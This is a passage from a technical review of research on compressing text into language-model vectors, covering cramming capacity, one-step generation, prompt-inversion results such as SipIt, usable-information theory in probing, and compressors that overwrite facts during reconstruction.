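| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The books came from PG19, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave almost the same results, with a maximum of 1,568 tokens and a gain of 4,769 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, so memorization doesn't explain the capacity. The random texts consisted of words drawn from a list of 100,000, with no grammar or topic to help predict the next word.

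### The same number of bits for novels and random words

Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed about twice as many tokens of prose as of random words from one vector, but the information gain was nearly the same. The vector only has to supply what the model cannot predict, which is less per token in prose. Adding the vector raised the number of correctly predicted tokens by 1,094 in the books and 623 in the random texts. The information gain was therefore 4.4 bits per extra token in the books and 7.3 in the random texts.

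Kuratov and colleagues found that each Llama model could reproduce a text from one vector if the text's total surprise, in bits, was below a threshold for that model. Above the threshold, the vector still reduced the surprise by roughly the same amount, but some tokens stayed wrong. Tarasov and colleagues later found a similar pattern for single tokens. They added tokens to the target one by one and counted the optimisation steps each one needed. Tokens with higher surprise under the unaided model tended to need more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and a positive correlation in all 50 texts.

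For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains of 4,866 and 4,541 bits are only 7.4 and 6.9 per cent of the vector's 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues point out that the original text, stored as an ordinary file, takes up about 0.8 times as much space as the vector. The compression ratio of 1,568 therefore compares the number of tokens with the number of vectors, not their sizes in bits. Compressing text this way would reduce the computation needed for attention, but it saves no disk space.

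Part of the capacity goes unused because many different vectors produce the same text. The bits that distinguish these vectors carry no information about the text.

The measure accounts for another part, because information gain depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Tarasov and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped penalising the model once the correct token had a small lead over its rivals. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced 1,557 tokens instead of 1,424, but the gain fell from 4,644 bits to 2,141. In another run, Gemma-3-4B reproduced 416 tokens of fan fiction with an average gain of −118 bits. This can happen when the correct token is the top choice but has a low probability, with the rest spread over many alternatives. So 7 per cent is what the standard fitting procedure achieves, not the most the vector can hold.

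### Almost every token right, and the text still lost

The 99 per cent threshold applies under teacher forcing, which can hide a failure in free generation. Tarasov and colleagues fitted vectors to 1,568-token texts with Llama-3.1-8B in several runs, some of which came closer to perfection than others:

| Teacher-forced accuracy | Average errors in 1,568 tokens | Accuracy in free generation |
|---|---|---|
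| 99.07% | 15 | 0.4% |
| 99.72% | 4 | 1.3% |
| 99.96% | 0.6 | 40.4% |

The middle column follows from the first. Free generation only starts to work when many of the texts have no errors at all.

In the run with 99.07 per cent accuracy, the model got the first and second tokens wrong in all 50 texts, so free generation diverged from the original text immediately. These were only 2 of the 15 errors in each text, so Tarasov and colleagues' statement that almost all errors occur at these two positions can't be right for this run.

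The early errors probably occur because the model has almost nothing except the vector to go on at the start. The loss is an average over 1,568 tokens, so getting the first two wrong raises it only slightly. Tripling the weight of those two tokens left the first wrong in only 28 per cent of texts, but the second was still wrong in 96 per cent. Free generation reached only 1.5 per cent.

Progressive cramming, their alternative, aims for perfect accuracy throughout:

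1. Fit the vector to the first token alone until the model gets it right.
2. Add the next token to the target and continue from the vector just found, until the model gets every token right.
3. Repeat until a new token needs more than 1,000 steps, or the whole text more than 10,000.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380 across texts). Most of the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues reported therefore remains under a stricter standard.

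Ordinary free generation reproduced only about 70 per cent of the text, even when accuracy under teacher forcing was perfect. Free generation should then be perfect too, because a model that gets every token right always predicts the next one from the correct text. But fitting stops as soon as the correct token scores higher than every other token, however small the margin. The software also adds numbers in a different order when the text grows one token at a time, and the resulting rounding differences can put a wrong token first.

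Most of the lost tokens came back when the researchers ran the model at the same fixed length as during fitting. They also made the vectors more robust by requiring a minimum lead for every token and giving extra weight to tokens that fell short. With a large enough required lead, free generation was perfect, but the average text length dropped to 700 tokens.

### Hundreds of tokens in one step

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed the earlier tokens from the input. They fitted two vectors, e and m, and gave the frozen model e followed by repeated copies of m, with one position for each token of the text. The model had to output the whole text in a single pass. Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of prose this way, or 512 tokens of random words, again at 99 per cent accuracy. Prose has a smaller advantage over random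 words here than when the model generates token by token, probably because the model can't use one word to predict the next.

A single repeated vector failed even on two-token texts, where Llama-3.2-1B averaged 45 per cent accuracy. In Llama models, position affects only how attention is divided, not the values themselves, so when all the inputs are identical, every position ends up in the same state and predicts the same token. Putting a different vector at the start lets the positions differ, because each can give that vector a different share of attention. Badger unrolled his vectors to avoid the same problem.

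Only one of the two vectors has to be specific to the text. When Mezentsev and Oseledets shared either e or m among 256 texts and kept the best of ten random starts, accuracy stayed at 99 per cent or above. With a single start, it averaged 83 to 86 per cent.

Generating a text in one step was on average 279 times as fast as generating it token by token. This figure excludes the time spent fitting the vectors, which took up to 5,000 optimisation steps per text.

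### Width is not what limits trained compressors

Deng and colleagues tested gist tokens that each stood for 4 to 32 tokens of text. They used Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that reproduced 1,568 tokens of prose and 792 tokens of random words from one input vector. Even 792 tokens is about 25 times the most that a gist token had to hold. Their better gist tokens also had more room than one input vector, because they kept keys and values in every layer. Tarasov and colleagues did something similar by fitting a separate vector for each layer, and Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced 8,192 tokens. Longer texts did not fit in the graphics processor's memory.

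The width of the vectors therefore cannot explain why trained compressors lose text at these ratios. Counting bits already suggested this, but the fitted vectors also show that a language model can turn those bits back into text, which a count alone can't establish.

These results don't show that a compressor could find such vectors in one pass. The optimiser measures the model's errors on the text thousands of times and corrects the vector each time. A compressor produces its vectors once and can't check them.

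The arrangement of the solutions makes the task harder. Tarasov and colleagues ran the optimiser several times from the same vector, varying only the step size. The resulting vectors were equally good, but on average they were about one and a half times as far from each other as from the starting point. Kuratov and colleagues found that points on a straight line between two solutions for the same text gave errors. A compressor trained to imitate fitted vectors could easily average several good solutions into a bad one.

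No small region of the space contains solutions for all texts. Tarasov and colleagues restricted the vectors for 50 texts to a shared set of 256 directions and fitted the directions and vectors together. From these vectors, SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, reproduced an average of 742 tokens. When they kept the same directions and fitted vectors to 50 new texts, the average fell to 9.

A compressor may be easier to train for one-step generation. Mezentsev and Oseledets also found that straight lines between solutions failed, but they could connect the solutions with gentle curves at most 1.2 times as long. They take this as a sign that a compressor could learn to produce such vectors, though they did not train one.

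A compressor can learn its own code instead of imitating the optimiser if the decoder is trained with it. Badger's mixer autoencoder compressed a 512-token passage into one vector in a single pass, and its decoder rebuilt 92 per cent of the tokens from that vector. This is harder when the decoder is a frozen language model that was never trained on the code.

*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise between one pass and thousands of steps, writing a text into a few memory vectors with at most five optimisation steps on a reconstruction loss. So few steps can work because both the starting vectors and the language model are trained for them beforehand. In the main test, the system had to store pairs of two-character keys and values and return the value for a given key. It stored more pairs than systems that wrote to a memory of the same size without optimisation.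 More optimisation steps consistently increased capacity, while rereading the text gave small or uneven gains. In this task, therefore, the writing method limited performance before the memory size did.

### What the frozen model contributes

Models with the same vector width can have very different capacities. Kuratov and colleagues tested several models that take vectors of 2,048 numbers, and their limits ranged from 128 tokens for OPT-1.3B to 512 for Llama-3.2-1B. Pythia-2.8B takes wider vectors, of 2,560 numbers, but its limit was also 128 tokens. A capacity as large as 512 tokens isn't limited to transformers, since Mamba-1.4B, which processes text through a recurrent state instead of attention, also reached it.

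Tarasov and colleagues tested the effect of depth by keeping only the first few layers of a model, briefly training the shortened model to recover from the cut, and then running progressive cramming. The table gives the average number of tokens reproduced.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B (24 layers) | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
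| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

They conclude that capacity rises steadily with both depth and model size. SmolLM2 is an exception on depth, since 8 of its layers did better than all 24. This may be due to the repair training, which the full models didn't receive. In a related test with 8 SmolLM2 layers, that training raised capacity from 241 tokens to 429. SmolLM2 also beat the much larger Qwen3-8B at 2 and 4 layers, so size doesn't reliably predict capacity across model families.

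Wider vectors also hold more text. When the researchers cut three SmolLM2 models to eight layers each, capacity rose from 42 tokens at a width of 576 to 429 tokens at a width of 2,048. That is a tenfold increase for a vector 3.6 times as wide, so the extra room in the vector is not the only reason. The wider model also has larger layers, which presumably help it turn the vector into text.

To test how much of the capacity depends on what the layers have learned, Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the transformer layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones and kept its trained input embeddings and output matrix. The model still reproduced 148 tokens, compared with 335 when fully trained, so fitting a vector to a text can work even when the transformer layers are untrained. When they randomised only the output matrix, capacity fell to about 34 tokens.

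### Steering and storing

Adding a fitted vector to a model's input can make the model less accurate, which should not happen if the vector holds the text's content in a form the model can use. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. For each question, they fitted a vector to the passage and placed it in front of the passage. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 63.5 to 43.3 per cent. Missing content can't explain these losses, because the model could still read the full text.

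On MMLU, the model had to write its answer after five worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2 per cent normally and 48.1 per cent when a fitted vector compressed the examples. When the vector compressed the question as well, the model produced no valid answers and scored zero. A random vector in the same place left the score at 62.7, so an unfamiliar input alone doesn't cause the collapse. The model may have failed because the vector was optimised to make it recite the examples and the question, and a model that starts reciting doesn't give an answer.

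The researchers blocked attention to the vector in selected layers to trace the harm. Blocking it in just one of the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction, while HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Blocking it in one late layer at a time changed very little, although the researchers had first suspected these layers because other tokens gave the vector most of their attention there.

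They then blocked several layers together. When they blocked from the first layer upwards, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal once the first several layers were blocked, but reconstruction failed. When they blocked from the last layer downwards, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers. The later tokens apparently take in information from the vector in the early layers and carry it forward in their own states, so blocking only the later layers makes no difference. The results were similar for Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. In all three models, the early layers that pass on the information needed to recite the text are also where the vector disrupts other tasks.

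Tarasov and colleagues conclude that a vector may steer the model to a text without holding content that the model can use flexibly. Their summary for the ICML conference goes further, saying that the vector "preserves no usable meaning". The experiments support the first claim better than the second. The vector stores the text in the information-theoretic sense, because the model can reproduce the text from it. When the text is a sequence of random words, the information needed to reproduce it can only come from the vector.

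After reciting the text, the model can also use it. In a small test with SmolLM2-1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues fitted vectors to 16 passages of 32 tokens and let the model keep writing after the end of each passage. A language model judged 10 of the 16 continuations relevant. By then, the model could attend to the recited passage as ordinary text, so compression no longer saved memory.

This outcome is unsurprising because the fitting procedure optimizes the vector only to produce the right next token. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) tried to add meaning to the vectors used in one-step generation. They pulled the vector e towards a sentence embedding of the same text, made by a separate model. A weak pull left the two vectors almost unrelated, and a strong one badly damaged reconstruction. Requiring only that texts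 with similar embeddings also have similar e vectors worked better. It made the two sets of similarities match more closely and kept reconstruction accurate. They did not test whether a model could answer questions from the resulting vectors.

GradMem includes such a test, and its results suggest that a reconstruction loss does not inevitably lead to steering. The system writes a text into memory vectors, removes the text, and answers questions from the vectors alone. With pretrained language models, it achieved competitive results on bAbI, a set of questions about simple stories, and on short passages from SQuAD. The main difference from cramming is that GradMem's language model had been trained to answer questions from vectors written this way, whereas the models in the cramming experiments had never learned to use such vectors.

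## Exact recovery of prompts, and what a failed probe can mean

A vector fitted to a single text can hold more than a thousand tokens, but Badger's decoders rebuilt only about 5 per cent of a 512-token passage from the last-token state that a language model computes in ordinary use. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this state nevertheless identifies the passage, because two different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token states in a decoder-only transformer, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

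### Why two prompts don't share a state

Let r(s; θ) be the final-layer state of the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite context length, at least one attention head in each layer, and components that are all real-analytic. It also assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number T of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

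$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts within the context length. Mathematicians call such a map injective.

A function is real-analytic if a power series describes it exactly around every point. Polynomials and exponentials qualify, as do the activation functions in all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked. The older ReLU activation does not, because it is flat for negative inputs and has a sharp corner at zero.

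For example, a model with one weight, w, might map the prompt "dog bites man" to the state w² and "man bites dog" to w. The prompts collide, meaning they get the same state, only if w is exactly 0 or 1. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being either.

The same reasoning works with billions of weights. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the last tokens differ, they switch off everything except the embeddings, so that the state directly reflects the last token. If the difference comes earlier, they point one attention head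 at the first position where the prompts differ. The number of prompt pairs is finite, so the weights that give at least one pair identical states still form a set of measure zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that training can't undo this with the usual language-modelling loss and step sizes below 1. Such a step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a whole region into a set of measure zero. A different loss can allow that. In the one-weight model, gradient descent on the loss (w − 1)² with a step size of 0.5 moves every starting weight to exactly 1 in one step, and the two prompts then collide.

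Exceptions exist, but someone has to construct them, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. The proof excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in practice. The theorem therefore describes an idealised training run, and researchers have to test how real models behave.

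Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other sources, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion pairs in total. No pair came within their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶ in any of the six language models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The very close pairs they examined were near-identical pieces of Python code, some of which differed only in the blank lines at the end.

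They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. With Gemma3-1B's large vocabulary, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

Another test placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, which always continues with "dog". The final states in Llama-3.1-8B were at least 6.2 apart. A model can therefore retain differences between prompts that don't affect its next word, though the distance doesn't show how easily a decoder could read them.

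### Recovering a prompt from all its states

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt, given the model and its state at every prompt position in some layer. It relies on each state depending only on the current token and the ones before it.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, a state has two numbers, and the hidden prompt is "blue red". SipIt runs the model on each candidate word and compares the result with the observed state:

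| Position | Words found so far | State if the word is "red" | State if "green" | State if "blue" | Observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | blue | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |

The match at position 1 is "blue". SipIt keeps that word, tries each of the three possible words at position 2, and finds "red". Each position takes at most three tests, so a 20-word prompt takes at most 60. With only the last state, the obvious method would be to test whole prompts, and there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, of them.

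The gap is far larger with a real vocabulary. SipIt needs at most about a million tests to recover a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering a prompt from a single state to future work. Their recovery results don't contradict Badger's low scores, because SipIt gets a separate vector for each token, while Badger's decoder gets one vector for the whole passage.

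SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test with GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts, including ten that were random strings of tokens. Each prompt took an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SipIt was equally successful with 100-token prompts, and with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it tried an average of less than 0.25 per cent of the vocabulary per token.

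Słowikowski and Majewski inverted the same kind of GPT-2 states with a different search. SipIt checks an actual token at every step. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until it nearly reproduces the observed state, then tests the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to it. The results on web text depended heavily on how long the search ran and how many tokens it was allowed to test:

| Search | Optimisation steps per token | Nearest tokens available for testing | Prompts recovered exactly |
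|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

SipIt recovered all 100 prompts tested from the same collection, taking 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 for the high-accuracy search. The model and the kind of state were the same throughout, so the rise from 35 to 100 per cent comes from the search. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The search also provides a way to detect errors. It runs each chosen token through the model, and the mismatch accumulated by the end of a prompt is about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token was wrong. A trained probing decoder lacks this check because it never runs its answer back through the compressor.

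### What the theorem says about a failed probe

If every prompt has its own last-token state, the state determines the prompt, and in exact arithmetic the mutual information between them equals the prompt's full entropy. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails on such a state, "it is not because the information is missing". This applies to Badger's scores. Zhao and colleagues describe the fall in recovery with longer passages as an information bottleneck effect, but it too was a fall in how much their decoder could extract.

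The theorem is less helpful for comparing models. It holds at random initialization too, so by this standard an untrained transformer retains all of its prompt, as a trained one does. It also gives no estimate of the work needed to recover the prompt.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows how hard that can be. It extends the theorem from a model's states to its output probabilities, then considers a model whose hidden instructions tell it to love a certain animal and which produces only number sequences. With unlimited data, the numbers would identify the instructions, because no other instructions would fit them equally well. But with 10,000 samples, seven standard search methods didn't name the animal in any of 20 runs. The paper's own method named it in 18, though it recovered a paraphrase of the instructions and not their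 exact words.

### Gist tokens, rounding and noise

The argument should extend to many gist-token compressors. In ICAE, the gist tokens come after the text, so the final gist token's state is the last-token state of a slightly longer sequence. The construction that separates two prompts still works, because an attention head can attend from the gist token to the first token where the prompts differ. It also works for a gist token in the middle of a text, if the prompts differ in a token it can attend to. A full proof would have to cover the changed attention masks and any added weights. If that proof succeeds, even a very low score on Deng and colleagues' probe can't show that their gist tokens lack the text in the strict sense.

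The argument does not cover some compressors. A slot that only averages token embeddings has the same value for every order of its tokens, so the distance between its values for any two orderings is zero whatever the weights. The proof has to exclude this case, in which no decoder can do better than guess the order.

Finite precision also limits exact recovery. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, the same as a fitted input vector, which is too few to give every prompt its own state once prompts are longer than about 3,860 tokens. The model accepts 128K tokens, so some prompts must share a final state. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but ordinary prose eventually reaches the same limit. In the fitting experiments, novels carried at least 3.1 bits of surprise per token for this model. At that rate, a text longer than about 21,000 tokens contains more bits than the state can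 store.

For shorter texts, rounding matters more than storage. Each rounding to bf16, a common 16-bit number format, can introduce a relative error of up to 0.4 per cent, and the errors build up. According to *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026), a case study of Gemma-4, states computed in bf16 typically differ by 0.3 to 1.3 per cent from those computed with 32 bits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran the same prompts through TinyLlama-1.1B in two 16-bit formats and found that the last-layer states were 0.93 apart on average.

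That is nearly a million times the collision threshold of Nikolaou and colleagues, and more than the distance of 0.62 between their two closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the scale of their states may too, but it suggests that changing the number format could move a state as far as a small change in the prompt does. Most prompts are much further apart than the closest pair, and rounding usually repeats exactly on the same hardware and software. The collision tests are therefore good evidence that states are distinct on one machine, but weaker evidence that a state still identifies its prompt after noise.

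Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt recovers the prompt exactly as long as noise moves the observed state at each position by less than Δ/2. Here Δ is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position after the same earlier tokens. If the closest two states are 0.4 apart, for instance, SipIt tolerates any error below 0.2.

SipIt also recovered every prompt from models with weights rounded to four bits. But if the search uses the same rounded weights as the model that produced the states, the rounding doesn't act as noise. Von Strauss ran a harder test by rounding the states themselves. In Llama and Qwen models, he found no collisions at eight bits and a modest number at four, mostly in the deepest layers.

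He also reports that the distance between states, per differing token, shrinks as prompts get longer. This may be mostly due to how he measured it. He compared randomly chosen texts, which differ at nearly every position, so doubling the length roughly doubles the number of differing tokens. Dividing a fairly stable distance by that number gives a smaller result for longer prompts, even if a single changed word remains just as easy to detect.

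### Information that a decoder can use

Mutual information treats a state as a complete record of the prompt even if no feasible decoder could read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on who is reading. They start from a predictive family 𝒱, the set of decoders that the reader is allowed to use. It could contain all linear models, for example, or all transformers of a certain size. For a text X and its compressed representation Z, the usable information is

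$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid Z)$$

where

$$H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \; \mathbb{E}\,[-\log f[Z](X)]$$

The second line is the lowest average NLL that any decoder f in the family can reach when it receives Z. The term with ∅ is the lowest average NLL that any decoder in the family can reach with no vectors. Usable information is the difference between the two. Kuratov and colleagues' information gain has the same form but uses one frozen language model instead of the family.

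If the family of decoders contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, less information is usually usable. But a stronger family doesn't always have more usable information, because it may also be better at predicting the text without the vectors. For example, a decoder that has memorized a famous speech and can already predict it gains nothing from vectors that store it.

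The family must include the option of ignoring the vectors, so the average can't be negative. The value for a single text can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, because a decoder that does well on average may still do worse on that text with the vectors than without them. An experiment that finds a negative average, such as Tarasov and colleagues' run with −118 bits, has not measured the best use of the vectors.

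A small cipher shows how much depends on the family. Take a code of three random digits, a, b and c, and encipher it as

$$p = a + b, \qquad q = b + c, \qquad r = a + b + c$$

keeping only the last digit of each sum. The code 731 becomes 041. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it, since a = r − q, c = r − p and b = p − a, again keeping only the last digit. The cipher text therefore has the full 9.97 bits of mutual information with the code.

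Now suppose each decoder can use only one cipher digit to predict a digit of the code. The cipher digit p is the sum of a and b, and since b is random, p is equally likely to be any digit whatever a is. The same is true of every other pairing of a cipher digit with a code digit, so these decoders do no better than guessing.

| Cipher digits the decoder may use for each prediction | Usable information | What it can recover |
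|---|---|---|
| One | 0 bits | nothing |
| Two | 6.64 bits | the first and last digits |
| Three | 9.97 bits | the whole code |

If a program deciphers the text first, the one-digit decoder can copy the answer, and its usable information rises from 0 to 9.97 bits, while mutual information stays at 9.97 bits. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages and describe the increase as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the inequality still holds for mutual information, and that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

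In these terms, a transformer's middle layers can hold more usable information than its embeddings, though not more mutual information. Badger's practical definition of invertibility also amounts to choosing a predictive family with limited computing time.

Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate between high-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for estimates of usable information when the family is not too complex, and these bounds tighten as the number of samples grows. With a very flexible family and few samples, the decoder overfits and the estimate can be far off.

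### The argument over how strong a probe should be

Researchers argued about these questions before anyone used probes on compressed text. They trained small classifiers on the states of language models to predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun. Many preferred simple classifiers, arguing that a powerful one might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the states.

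In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against deliberately choosing a weaker probe. Any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so a weaker one makes the estimate worse.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same embeddings, because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. If so, the embeddings contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe could only confirm this, so researchers would learn something about language from it but nothing about BERT. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved the same assumption for decoder-only models.

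Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiment. In theory, BERT's embedding of a word in context can't contain less information about its part of speech than a simple embedding of the word alone. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower, because the probes had too little training data to extract all the information. They concluded that future work should define and measure ease of extraction.

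Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed such a measure a month earlier in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because Alice only has to send what the probe can't predict. But Bob needs the probe as well, so the bits needed to describe it also count.

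In their online version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first small block of n₁ labels without any help, at log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, larger one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{j-1}(B_j)}$$

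where S is the number of blocks, Bⱼ stands for the labels in block j, and Pⱼ₋₁(Bⱼ) is the probability that the probe gives them after training on all the earlier blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short message, and one that needs most of the data gives a long message even if its final accuracy is high. In another version, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and complicated probes cost more. The two versions agreed closely in their experiments.

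A decoder that learns by filling in a lookup table has to see ten cases to read a digit in plain text, 100 to decipher the first or last digit of the code, and 1,000 to decipher the middle digit. With enough examples it reaches perfect accuracy on all of them, but the description length is much greater for the cipher. A decoder that could already subtract would need far fewer examples, so description length also depends on the decoder.

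Voita and Titov used description length to find differences that barely showed up in accuracy. A part-of-speech probe reached 97.8 per cent accuracy with the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 95.7 per cent when the layers above the word embeddings were random. The online description length was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one. Description length also distinguished real tags from randomly assigned ones in a case where accuracy was higher for the random tags.

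In Deng and colleagues' results, the strong decoder got twice as many tokens right as the weak one at a compression ratio of 8. Pimentel and colleagues would keep only the strong decoder's score, because it is the better lower bound. Voita and Titov would treat the difference as a finding, because content that only a large decoder can extract is hard to extract. They would want to know how quickly each decoder learned, which a single accuracy measurement after 2,000 steps doesn't capture. Recording the learning curve would take little extra work. If every training batch contains new texts, the decoder's losses during training already add up to an online description length.

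Usable information is measured relative to a family of decoders, so the two scores, which belong to different families, don't contradict each other. The right family depends on the purpose. Someone worried that stored vectors might leak private text should use the strongest decoder available. Finding out why a particular reader gives wrong answers requires a family that resembles that reader, because a much stronger decoder could give a misleadingly good result.

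Pimentel and colleagues objected to baselines with random labels and proposed degrading the representation instead. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrowed the dispute by showing that the two kinds of control are equivalent if the control is random. Others have since adopted usable information, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare the representations of different models.

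Both that paper and *Data Checklist* also use a conditional version, which measures what a representation adds to something the decoder already has. For a decoder under teacher forcing, that something is the earlier tokens, W:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to X \mid W) = H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid W) - H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid W, Z)$$

Ye and colleagues' probe measured only the last term. The first term is what the missing text-only control would have supplied.

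## Text that the decoder supplies from its own knowledge

A decoder that has just produced "Albert Einstein was born in" will probably continue with "Germany", whether or not the vectors contain the country. This contribution from the decoder is called the language prior. It raises reconstruction scores even when the vectors lack the information, but it can also introduce errors. If the original passage had "France" instead, a decoder that relies on general knowledge would still write "Germany". The sentence would be fluent and only one word would be wrong, but someone may later ask about that word.

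### Better reconstructions and worse answers

For *When Less is More* (2026), researchers from Baidu and three universities trained language models of nine sizes, from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, to compress each 256-token segment of text into 64, 16 or 4 vectors (compression ratios of 4, 16 and 64). They trained each compressor to produce vectors that helped a frozen Llama model with eight billion parameters reproduce the segment and predict the next one. Unlike a probing decoder, this decoder therefore worked with vectors made to suit it.

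The researchers measured reconstruction with BLEU and then used questions to check particular details. Some questions were about passages that contradict common knowledge, such as one that says Einstein was born in France. The answer choices included the passage's answer and plausible ones from general knowledge, but only the passage's answer counted as correct. To test exact relations, another language model wrote 20 questions per passage on points such as who did what to whom, what a pronoun refers to and which noun a qualifier belongs to. Fifteen had answers that appear word for word in the passage, and the other five had no answer there, to catch invented details.

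These are the results at a compression ratio of 16:

| Compressor | BLEU | Counterfactual facts | Exact relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
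| Llama 3.2, 90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Between the 3B and 90B Llama compressors, BLEU rose by five points, while accuracy fell by 17 points on facts and 23 on relations. Up to three or four billion parameters, accuracy held steady or improved as compressors grew. Results were similar at the other two ratios. For example, at ratio 64, the 90B model again had the higher BLEU (0.33 against 0.29) and the lower accuracy on facts (0.53 against 0.62).

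The researchers distinguish two failures. In knowledge overwriting, a familiar fact replaces the one in the source. For example, a passage about the blue-banded bee, when reconstructed from the 90B compressor's vectors, became a passage about the honey bee. In semantic drift, the topic stays the same but the relations between the things described change. In the original of the same passage, the bee shakes pollen loose from flowers, but in the reconstruction the flower shakes pollen onto the bees.

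Such changes barely lower BLEU, which combines the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the original. If one word in the middle of a 200-word passage is wrong, the four shares are 199/200, 197/199, 195/198 and 193/197, and BLEU is still 0.987, whether the wrong word is "the" or the name of the bee.

### Compressor, decoder or scoring

The decoder writes the reconstruction, so its knowledge is an obvious suspect. But the same decoder read the vectors of all nine compressors, and its general knowledge did not change between runs. Something in the vectors must therefore differ. The researchers also tried other decoders at ratio 16:

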